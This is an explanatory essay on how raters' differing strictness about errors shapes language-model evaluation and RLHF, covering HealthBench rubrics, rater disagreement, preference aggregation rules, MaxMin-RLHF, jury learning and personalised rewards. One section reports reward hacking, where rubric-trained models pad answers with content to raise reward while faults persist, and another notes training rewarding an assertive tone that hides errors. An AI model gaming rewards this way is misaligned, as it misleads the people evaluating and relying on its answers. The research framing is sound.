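The study first measured how much different errors affected people's overall opinion of an output. One group of online workers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, while another scored the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

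This could mean that people cared little about factual errors or didn't notice them. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed five language models, including Llama 2, to answer cautiously or assertively. Workers who didn't see these instructions checked the answers for errors and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. Both sets of figures exclude refusals.

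| Tone | Answers in which workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors.

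The researchers' percentages suggest that they checked about 50 to 60 answers for each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only about two answers. They also knew what they were testing. But the gap between their figures and the workers' is too large to dismiss for these reasons alone.

Dividing the workers' figure by the researchers' suggests that the workers caught roughly 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% in assertive ones. At those rates, Rita, who deducts 4 points for each error she notices, would deduct an average of 2.3 points per error in cautious answers and 0.4 in assertive ones. Although she applies the same standard to both, her average deduction would differ sixfold, more than the fourfold difference between her error weight and Nora's.

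*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found the same kind of effect when people looked for mistakes in a model's step-by-step reasoning about images and text. A confident tone reduced the odds of detecting a problem by about 39%, which would lower a detection rate of 50% to 38%. The tone had no significant effect on whether people agreed with the model's conclusion or how much they said they trusted it.

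People don't respond to every persuasive cue, however. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added markers to answers, such as appeals to authority or popular opinion. Human quality ratings stayed within 0.3 points of those of the original answers, while a language-model judge lowered its scores by 0.8 points for one authority marker and 1.6 for one popularity marker. These markers were separate from the wording of the answer, so they may be easier to ignore than a confident tone.

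Asking raters for their reasons may not reveal the effect either. A language model classified 61% of the written explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference as discussing correctness and only 0.3% as mentioning how authoritative an answer sounded. Wang and colleagues conclude that their instructions kept raters focused on substance, but a rater who misses an error because the answer sounds confident won't know to give that as a reason.

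Training can then reward an assertive tone. In Hosking and colleagues' data, scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models also differed in other ways.

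## Doctors who set penalty points for wrong medical answers

For HealthBench, doctors set penalty points for each kind of error in advance, whereas pairwise choices don't record how serious a rater considers an error. OpenAI released this set of 5,000 medical conversations in 2025 as a test for chatbots, not as training data. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

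Each conversation has a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the chatbot's next reply. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, count 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 per conversation. Physicians wrote them and gave each one between −10 and 10 points, excluding 0. Positive points reward something a good reply should do, and negative points penalize a fault. A judge model, GPT-4.1, then decides which criteria the reply meets. "Meeting" a negative criterion means having the fault. The score is

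score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints part of a rubric for grading replies to a user whose neck hurt from leaning over a phone. A reply earns 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for failing to advise the user to see a professional if symptoms such as numbness develop or get worse.

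### What the size of a penalty changes

Suppose these three criteria were the whole rubric. A reply that gives both pieces of advice earns all 15 possible points, but loses some if it leaves out the warning. A reply that includes the warning and the posture advice but doesn't mention texting earns 9 points, with no penalty.

| Penalty for leaving out the warning | All the advice, no warning | Posture advice and warning |
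|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| 5 (the doctor's choice) | 10/15 = 0.67 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| 8 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

The order of the replies changes when the penalty passes 6 points, the value of the texting advice. So a doctor who sets the penalty at 3 and one who sets it at 8 disagree about which reply is better, just as Nora and Rita did.

Dividing by the positive points removes differences in scale between doctors. If a doctor doubles every number in a rubric, the scores stay the same, so only the ratio of penalties to positive points matters. But that ratio also depends on how many good things the doctor thought to list, so each error can lower the score less in a more thorough rubric. If she added five more helpful criteria worth 6 points each, a reply that met all the positive criteria but left out the warning would score 40/45, or 0.89, with the same 5-point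 penalty.

Doctors can also penalize one omission twice. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a conversation about a hemophilia patient with a joint bleed and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user within the first two sentences to call for help, and deducts 10 for not directing the user to emergency care. A reply that never mentions emergency help therefore scores 20 points less than one that mentions it at once. The reply in the paper earned 7 points for recommending fluids and lost 10, for a score of −3 out of 25, or −0.12. Without the deduction, it would have scored 0.28. *PRBench* (2025), a test for law and finance with the same range of points, told its experts to avoid overlapping criteria so that they wouldn't count the same thing twice.

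Papers differ on what happens to a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues raise it to zero for each conversation, so a harmful reply can't score lower than a useless one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure as averaging the scores first and limiting only the average to between 0 and 1.

### Standards that differ between conversations

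HealthBench has one rubric per conversation, so if a single doctor writes it, only her standard applies to that conversation. One doctor might deduct 8 points for a missing warning in a conversation about neck pain, while another might deduct 3 for the same omission in a conversation about back pain.

Agreement coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha would not detect this difference, because they compare judgments of the same item and each item here has only one set of points. Researchers can still measure whether raters agree that a reply lacks the warning, but raters could agree perfectly even though the omission leaves one reply with a score of 0.47 and the other with 0.80. If doctors write rubrics mainly for their own specialties, a chatbot trained on those rubrics could learn to be careful about warnings in one field and careless in another.

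Such differences can be detected only if at least two doctors write rubrics for the same case. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 cases, with two clinicians working independently on each case. The rubrics were for notes that an AI system had written from recorded appointments. For each case, a judge model used both rubrics to score the same ten notes.

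The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions of the system and between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the rubrics order three quarters of the pairs of notes the same way. The figures for the last three versions are lower partly because those versions wrote better notes, which are harder to rank. When the judge model scored a note again with the same rubric, the score typically didn't change, so the disagreement came from the rubrics.

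Shah and colleagues checked that each rubric matched its author's opinion. They accepted a rubric only if it ranked the author's favorite note above her least favorite in three rounds of scoring, and 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed. This check can't detect an unusual standard, because it compares each rubric only with its own author's preferences. The study also can't separate the choice of criteria from the choice of points, and its rubrics had no penalties. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, funded the clinicians' work and employs several of the researchers.

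Rubrics written by language models vary too. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had one model write three rubrics for each programming task. Switching rubrics changed the scores about four times as much as repeating the judgment with the same rubric, even though the rubrics had nearly the same number of criteria.

*AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026) describes a way to measure disagreement about points alone. Several supervisors weight the same criteria, and the researchers divide the standard deviation of the weights by their mean. If three doctors set the penalty for the missing warning at 3, 5 and 8 points, the result is 47%. To use this method, HealthBench would need extra doctors to set points for its existing criteria.

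Other projects try to limit the differences in advance. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for letting people set points without explaining why one criterion matters more than another. *PRBench* defines point ranges, such as 8 to 10 for criteria an answer must meet to pass. Its experts agreed 93.9% of the time that the rubrics were valid, but that doesn't mean they would have chosen the same points.

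Some medical tests use fixed penalties, like the translators' table. *NPCBench* (2026), on a cancer of the nose and throat, deducts 2 points out of 10 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. *WHBench* (2026), on women's health, deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion and 1 for poor formatting. Fixed penalties treat conversations consistently, but a fatal error can lose no more points than any other major error. Zheng and colleagues' Chinese test gives 30 criteria equal weight and has no penalties. They acknowledge that this ignores that some errors are more dangerous than others.

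Published guidelines can settle some disputes about what belongs in a rubric. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a later test built from clinicians' questions. Guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. Most of the rest weren't clinical. Doctors can use a guideline to confirm that a reply should mention emergency care, but not to decide whether to deduct 3 points or 8 for leaving it out.

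### Whether a reply meets a criterion

OpenAI reduced its reliance on individual doctors by adding 34 "consensus criteria", which cover behavior that several doctors had agreed was important, such as referring emergencies. At least one of these criteria applies to 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations. Doctors can still disagree about whether a particular reply meets a criterion they agree is important.

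Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether replies met these criteria. In 29,511 cases, at least two physicians judged the same reply on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of those cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", much of their agreement could be due to chance. After correcting for chance, agreement works out to roughly 0.37 on the scale of Cohen's kappa.

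The physicians gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so these figures can't show whether they would have set the same penalty points.

Differences in leniency between physicians explain little of their disagreement, accounting for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often a physician marks criteria as met. A severity correction like the one for news summaries would therefore remove few disputes. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute another 81.8% of the variance to disagreement over particular cases and to chance, but this share also includes real differences between replies that both physicians saw. Judging by how often physicians disagreed, these differences make up more than a quarter of it.

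Unclear questions explain the disagreement better, but only partly. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation had missing information or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how many disagreements came from steady differences of opinion and how many from physicians who would have answered differently a second time.

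OpenAI's judge model, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Macro F1, the usual measure here, combines missed and false verdicts and weights "met" and "not met" equally. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the subject.

A model can agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other and still differ from them in severity. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 had a macro F1 of 0.779 with one group of physicians and 0.738 with another, close to the average of 0.772 between the groups. Yet it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the physicians. A judge model that did the same on a rubric with penalties would be strict about good points and lenient about errors, because a penalty applies only when the judge marks a negative criterion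 as met.

*MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese test based on online consultations, found that physicians and GPT-5 agreed more about negative criteria (coefficient 0.920) than about positive ones (0.768). But if most replies lack the listed faults, "not met" is usually an easy verdict.

### Using rubrics as rewards

A rubric can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions from datasets other than HealthBench. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The researchers used HealthBench only to test the model, so the experiment did not measure the effect of training on doctors' penalties.

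The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. If a rubric gives every answer a low score, the effect cancels out, as a rater's severity does in a pairwise comparison. The ratio of penalties to positive points still matters, because it affects which answers score above average.

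Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways to calculate the reward. The first added up fixed weights: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. In the second, a judge model used the rubric to give a single score from 1 to 10, so the penalty for an error depended on the model's judgment. The second method did better overall, and improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that had no rubric.

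In a separate experiment they did train on HealthBench, using about 3,500 of its conversations and keeping 1,000 others for testing.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge model's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge model's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

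The gap between the last two rows is too small to show that either kind of rubric is better. The setup in the last row appears to be the same one that scored 37.2% in another of the paper's tables. The rubric-based results used the judge's overall score, so they don't test the effect of adding up the doctors' points.

Removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference: the result was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model-written criteria were too vague, because anticipating serious mistakes takes expertise. In *ClinAlign* (2026), rubrics edited by doctors trained better models than the unedited drafts did, which gives some support to this explanation.

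*RubricsTree* (2026) also uses HealthBench for training, but only conversations with consensus criteria. It calls those criteria "deterministic, unambiguous", which is hard to reconcile with physicians disagreeing in 22.5% of cases.

### When extra content pays for errors

When writing a rubric, listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing everything that might be wrong with it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded content, while 8.6% rewarded avoiding faults. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for avoiding faults that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. If these shares reflect the criteria's weights, the extra content raised the reward by about 13 percentage points and the extra faults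 lowered it by about 0.2.

Negative points don't necessarily correct this imbalance. The penalties in the neck and hemophilia rubrics are both for leaving something out, so a chatbot can avoid them by writing more.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a judge model increase the weight of criteria about faults. The penalty for breaking one of these criteria should be at least as large as what the answer could gain from the extra content the criterion is meant to prevent, and the new weight can't be lower than the original. If this were applied to doctors' penalty points, it would mainly raise those set by lenient doctors. If the extra content could earn 6 points, a 3-point penalty would have to rise to at least 6, while an 8-point penalty could stay the same.

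Other methods stop good points from making up for a serious failure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an answer can earn credit for a group of criteria only if it satisfies all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if the answer clearly fails even one essential criterion. For questions about images, *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels all other credit after a confirmed serious mistake.

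An all-or-nothing rule makes it irrelevant whether a doctor would deduct 3 points or 8, but it makes disputes about whether an answer meets a criterion matter more. Suppose two physicians disagree about whether the reply on neck pain contains an adequate warning. With the original 5-point penalty, their verdicts produce scores of 1.00 and 0.67. If the all-or-nothing rule treats the warning as essential, the scores are 1.00 and 0.

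## What averaging, voting and separate models do with strict and lenient raters

When one doctor writes a rubric, that doctor decides how heavily to penalize each error. When many raters judge the same answers, developers have to combine the raters' standards, and the formula they use can determine which answer ranks highest.

Suppose a chatbot could answer a question in three ways. Answer A is the most helpful but contains three errors, B is less helpful and contains one, and C is brief and correct. Sixty percent of the raters are lenient and deduct 1 point per error, while the other 40% are strict and deduct 5.

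| Answer | Helpfulness | Errors | Lenient score | Strict score | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7 | −5 | 2.2 | −5 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

B has the highest average. A wins a majority vote, because 60% of raters prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. A also wins a Borda count, in which each rater gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. A averages 1.2 points per rater, B 1.0 and C 0.8. C wins under the maximin rule, which selects the answer scored highest by the less satisfied group.

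The raters in this example were all careful, and they agree about how helpful each answer is and how many errors it has, yet every answer wins under some rule. Each lenient rater scores A 1 point higher than B, but each strict rater scores it 7 points lower. Each strict rater scores C 1 point higher than B, but each lenient rater scores it 3 points lower.

### How preference training became a Borda count

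Developers who train a reward model on pairwise comparisons get a Borda count, usually without choosing to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for any data with "hidden context". Hidden context is information that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as the rater's identity, the criterion she was applying or a momentary lapse of attention.

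The Bradley-Terry formula fits best when it predicts as many wins for each answer as the answer actually had. An answer with more wins therefore gets a higher reward. In the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 40%, and the best-fitting rewards are 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The formula then gives A a 57% chance of beating B and a 63% chance of beating C, which average out to A's actual win rate of 60%.

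The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any value, and raters who compare every pair equally often. The last condition matters a lot in practice. Suppose the chatbot also produces answer D, a slightly worse version of B with a helpfulness of 6 and one error. Every rater prefers B to D. A still beats each other answer by 60% to 40%. But B now wins 40% of its comparisons with A, 60% with C and 100% with D. Its average is 67%, so it gets the highest reward. If raters never compared B with D, A would come first again.

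Voting theorists call an answer like A, which beats every other answer head to head, a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose the Condorcet winner among the known defects that reward models inherit from the Borda count. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can give countless answers, and the mix of answers changes as developers train it and collect more data. The reward model's ranking could then change even if no rater's opinion did.

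Dropping the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues describe a family of training objectives that reward an answer according to how often people prefer it to the starting model's answers. In the simplest version, the reward equals that probability. This is also a Borda count, but it gives more weight to the starting model's most common answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that a Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. If the strict raters in the three-answer example pretended to prefer B to C, B would win 70% of its comparisons and overtake A. The strict raters would then get an answer they score at 2 instead of one they score at −5. They could also manipulate an average by giving B a −5, which would make C the winner.

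### Why comparisons can't reveal the average

If the strict raters deducted 10 points per error instead of 5, they would score the answers −20, −3 and 3. They would make the same choices, but C would have the highest average, at 3.0 against 2.4 for B. An algorithm given only the choices can't distinguish 5-point deductions from 10-point ones, so it will get the average wrong in at least one of the two cases.

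Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm can correctly rank answers by their average value to raters for every possible population, even with unlimited comparisons. Their model assumes that a rater always picks the answer she values more. If raters are instead inconsistent when they value two answers almost equally, a rater's repeated choices give some information about how strongly she feels, but few projects collect them.

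The two orders match if raters' scores vary around the average independently from answer to answer, and by similar amounts for every answer. Random slips could meet this condition, but differences in how much weight raters give errors don't, because every additional error widens the gap between lenient and strict scores. In the example, that gap is 12 points for A, 4 for B and zero for C.

Ignoring how strongly people feel can badly hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US program for low-income students. The few who need the grants lose a great deal if the chatbot stops mentioning them. An average would count that loss, which a Borda count mostly misses. But averages give extra influence to whoever has the most extreme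 scores, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

They tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset in which some comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and others about which was less harmful. The data given to the reward model didn't indicate which was which. They then checked how often the model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

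| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Using a distributional reward model and scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted rewards reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%. This method resembles the maximin rule and doesn't need a record of who made which choice.

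### MaxMin-RLHF: training for the least satisfied group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the maximin rule directly. They look for the chatbot that maximizes

the lowest average reward of any group − β × drift from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The method doesn't need to know the groups in advance:

1. Choose the number of groups and give each one its own reward model.
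2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat the second step until the groups settle.
4. Train the chatbot. At every update, find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the chatbot in that group's favor.

To show why separate reward models might help, researchers trained a single reward model on ratings from two groups of raters, which GPT-4 simulated using different instructions.

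| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Even when the majority outnumbered the minority by only two to one, the reward model did no better than guessing on the minority's choices, and at ten to one it was wrong more often than right. In the three-answer example, a reward model that fully adopted the lenient majority's ranking would incorrectly predict every choice by a strict rater.

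Chakraborty and colleagues then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the starting model. On one pair of groups, the MaxMin chatbot won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model won 56% and 52% when the groups had equal numbers of raters, and 55% and 45% when the first group had ten times as many. The MaxMin chatbot seems to have been trained on equal groups, so the 1:1 result is the fairest comparison. The test used only 50 prompts, so an 8-point gap is about four answers. The clearer finding is that, with a single reward model and ten-to-one data, the win rate by the minority's standard fell below 50% on all three pairs of groups.

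In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was possible because the two preferences are compatible. When strict and lenient raters want incompatible things, as they often do, the method can give one group more of what it wants only by giving the other less.

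It may not even do so consistently, because neither the comparisons nor the maximin objective fixes a zero point for each group's rewards. Adding 2 points to all of the strict raters' scores would leave their choices unchanged, but their scores for A, B and C would become −3, 4 and 5. The lower of the two groups' scores would then be −3 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so B would win instead of C.

Developers could instead measure each group's gain over the starting model. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, its average score is 5.3 from lenient raters and 0 from strict ones. B improves on both figures, while A and C each leave one group worse off, so the maximin rule picks B. This seems more reasonable than picking C, but it depends on the choice of zero point as well as the maximin rule.

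The rule also ignores how large a group is. If 1% of raters deducted 50 points per error, the rule would protect them as much as the 40% who deduct 5. Training also takes a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less compute, describes the compute needed for several reward models and the instability of training as problems.

### Jury learning: choosing whose standard counts

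*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets developers choose the mix of raters openly. Its model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the text, the rater's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

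Gordon and colleagues tested their model on the toxicity-rated comments that Mishra and colleagues later used. In that dataset, 17,280 raters each scored at least 20 comments from 0 to 4. The model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same score for every rater on a given comment. Some of that gain probably comes from learning how severe each rater is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on this dataset in which adding a simple offset for each rater made predictions far more accurate.

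Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, but that figure doesn't measure whether the new classifications were better.

A jury of 12 also shows how sensitive the three-answer example is to the mix of raters. If the jurors average their scores, the result depends on the number of strict jurors as follows:

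| Strict jurors out of 12 | Winner |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | A |
| 2 to 8 | B |
| 9 | B and C tie |
| 10 to 12 | C |

So developers who disagreed about whether a fair jury should have four strict members or seven wouldn't need to settle that, at least for this question. Gordon and colleagues' software does a similar calculation for real comments, finding the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision.

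But developers usually choose jurors by traits such as gender or politics, which predicted strictness poorly in the PluriHarms ratings. A developer who wants four strict jurors would have to pick them by their past ratings, which the system allows.

### Shared features with personal weights

If each person can have a separate chatbot, nobody has to compromise. In the example, lenient users would get A and strict users would get C, for an average score of 5.4, compared with 4.4 if everyone got B.

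Training a full reward model for every user would take far too much data. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, split the work in two. Their model first learns a set of features from many raters' comparisons, then gives each person a weight for every feature:

reward for person h = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The features stay fixed for a new user, and only the weights need fitting. If the features were helpfulness and number of errors, the weights would describe Nora and Rita correctly, which a single reliability figure could not do.

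This might take little data, as the three answers show. A rater prefers A to B if she deducts less than 1.5 points per error, A to C if she deducts less than 2.3, and B to C if she deducts less than 4. Three comparisons therefore place her error weight in one of four ranges. But they can't distinguish a deduction of 5 from one of 50, and comparing two answers without errors would give no information about her error weight.

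Barreto and colleagues fitted the weights with 10 to 90 comparisons per new user. All the raters were simulated. In one test, they created 120 raters from pairs of opposite preferences. An ordinary reward model predicted new users' choices no better than chance, because the opposing choices canceled out. The model with personal weights did about as well as it had when raters mostly agreed, though in that earlier case it had no clear advantage over the ordinary model for two of the three new users.

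In another test, eight public reward models acted as raters, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. Personal weights matched or beat the ordinary reward model once there were enough comparisons. Real users may be harder to fit because they can be less consistent than simulated raters with fixed weights. Some people in PluriHarms rated nearly equivalent requests very differently.

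With personal weights, a lenient user would get answer A, with its three errors, because she or people like her didn't penalize errors heavily. That may be fine for spelling mistakes but not for wrong drug doses. Barreto and colleagues suggest limiting the features or weights to keep a chatbot in line with ethical norms and scientific consensus. For errors, this could mean a minimum deduction that applies to everyone.

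Most of these methods need more information from each rater than standard training does. With any of them, someone still has to decide how hard to punish errors when one chatbot has to serve everybody.

| Method | Data from each rater | Limit with one chatbot for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A single absolute rating is enough | People with extreme scores have the most influence |
| Standard preference training | A single comparison is enough | Strength of feeling is lost |
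| MaxMin-RLHF | An identifier and enough choices to find her group | A small group can outweigh all the others |
| Jury learning | An identifier, any traits used to pick jurors, and about 20 ratings | Somebody has to choose the jury |
| Personal weights | An identifier, then 10 to 90 comparisons from each new user | Somebody has to combine the weights |

The number of choices MaxMin-RLHF needs to tell which group a rater belongs to depends on how much the groups differ. If one group's reward model gives a rater's choice a 70% chance and the other gives it 50%, that choice multiplies the odds that she belongs to the first group by 1.4. Ten such choices multiply the odds by about 29. Choices that both models consider equally likely don't change the odds.

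### Three reasons to ask a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to combine ratings depends on why the developers asked for them in the first place. He distinguishes three roles for raters:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' own standard to more answers than the designers have time to judge.
- Evidence: raters help the designers find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks.
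- Authority: raters decide on behalf of the public, as a representative sample of it.

InstructGPT's developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. When raters stand in for the designers in this way, a rater who deducts 5 points where the designers would deduct 1 is misapplying their standard, and they can retrain her. The designers could also set the deduction themselves, so that raters would only need to count errors. At 2 points per error, the three answers score 4, 5 and 3, and B wins.

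A rater who provides evidence about a fact should have as much weight as her knowledge deserves, and Dawid and Skene introduced reliability weights for this purpose. If the designers want to know what a community thinks, she is more like a survey respondent. In that case, Coyne recommends recording the share of people who object instead of a majority label, and advises against checking raters by their agreement with each other or with the designers' answers. He advises against the same checks for raters with authority, but treats majority rule as the usual starting point for combining their judgments. Such a rater has a vote because she belongs to a representative group, and removing her for being too strict would undermine the group's claim to represent anyone.

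Suppose a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine, and only one of five raters fails the reply. Coyne treats factual accuracy as a matter of evidence, so the designers should look up the dose. If the strict rater is right, they should give her more weight on similar questions. A vote would overrule her four to one, and retraining her to match the others would remove the only correct judgment.

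Majority voting can still help with factual questions if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If five raters judge independently and each has a 70% chance of recognizing a wrong dose, the majority will recognize it 84% of the time. But if the error is subtle and each has only a 40% chance, the majority will recognize it 32% of the time, less often than a single rater would.

Looking up the dose doesn't settle how many points to deduct. Even if all five raters agree that the dose is slightly wrong, one might deduct 5 points and the others 1. Doctors could estimate how likely the error is to hurt someone, but the designers or the public have to decide how much helpfulness would make up for that risk, because that isn't a factual question. A rater may therefore deserve extra weight on whether there is an error but only an ordinary vote on how many points to deduct for it. A single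 overall score mixes the two judgments. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities and giving each a suitable role.

Suppose a user writes that an employer has rejected her job application, and the chatbot replies, correctly, that the application was badly written. One rater out of five fails the reply for being tactless. No reference book can show whether that rater is right. Coyne would normally leave tone to the designers, since a company has some right to decide how its product talks. But he treats offensiveness as a question about the community's standards, and a tactless reply could count as a matter of tone or of offensiveness.

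| Role | Strict about the wrong dose | Strict about the tactless reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Retrain her if the designers would deduct less | Retrain her if the company accepts blunt replies |
| Evidence | Check the dose and give her more weight if she is right | Count her among the people who object |
| Authority | Give her a vote on what the error should cost | Give her a vote on whether the chatbot may reply this way |

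Developers often leave raters' role unclear. OpenAI told InstructGPT raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't make clear whose idea of harmless to use. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters agree so little. A strict rater may be applying her own standard while a lenient one guesses at the company's, and they might agree if both knew which to use.

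Coyne also warns against claiming that raters have one role while using them in another. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with its designers shouldn't present the remaining ratings as the public's view, because that could make the company seem less responsible for harmful answers than it is.

He cites jury learning as an example of authority, but it only partly fits his account, which requires a random or representative group. In jury learning, developers choose the mix of jurors, and a model predicts what the jurors would say about a comment they never see.

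Separate ratings for accuracy, tone and helpfulness eventually have to be combined into one reward, and Coyne leaves open how much each should count. He proposes asking again whether the designers, people with relevant knowledge or the public should decide. In the three-answer example, whoever decides wouldn't have to agree on an exact figure, since B wins with any deduction between 1.5 and 4 points per error.
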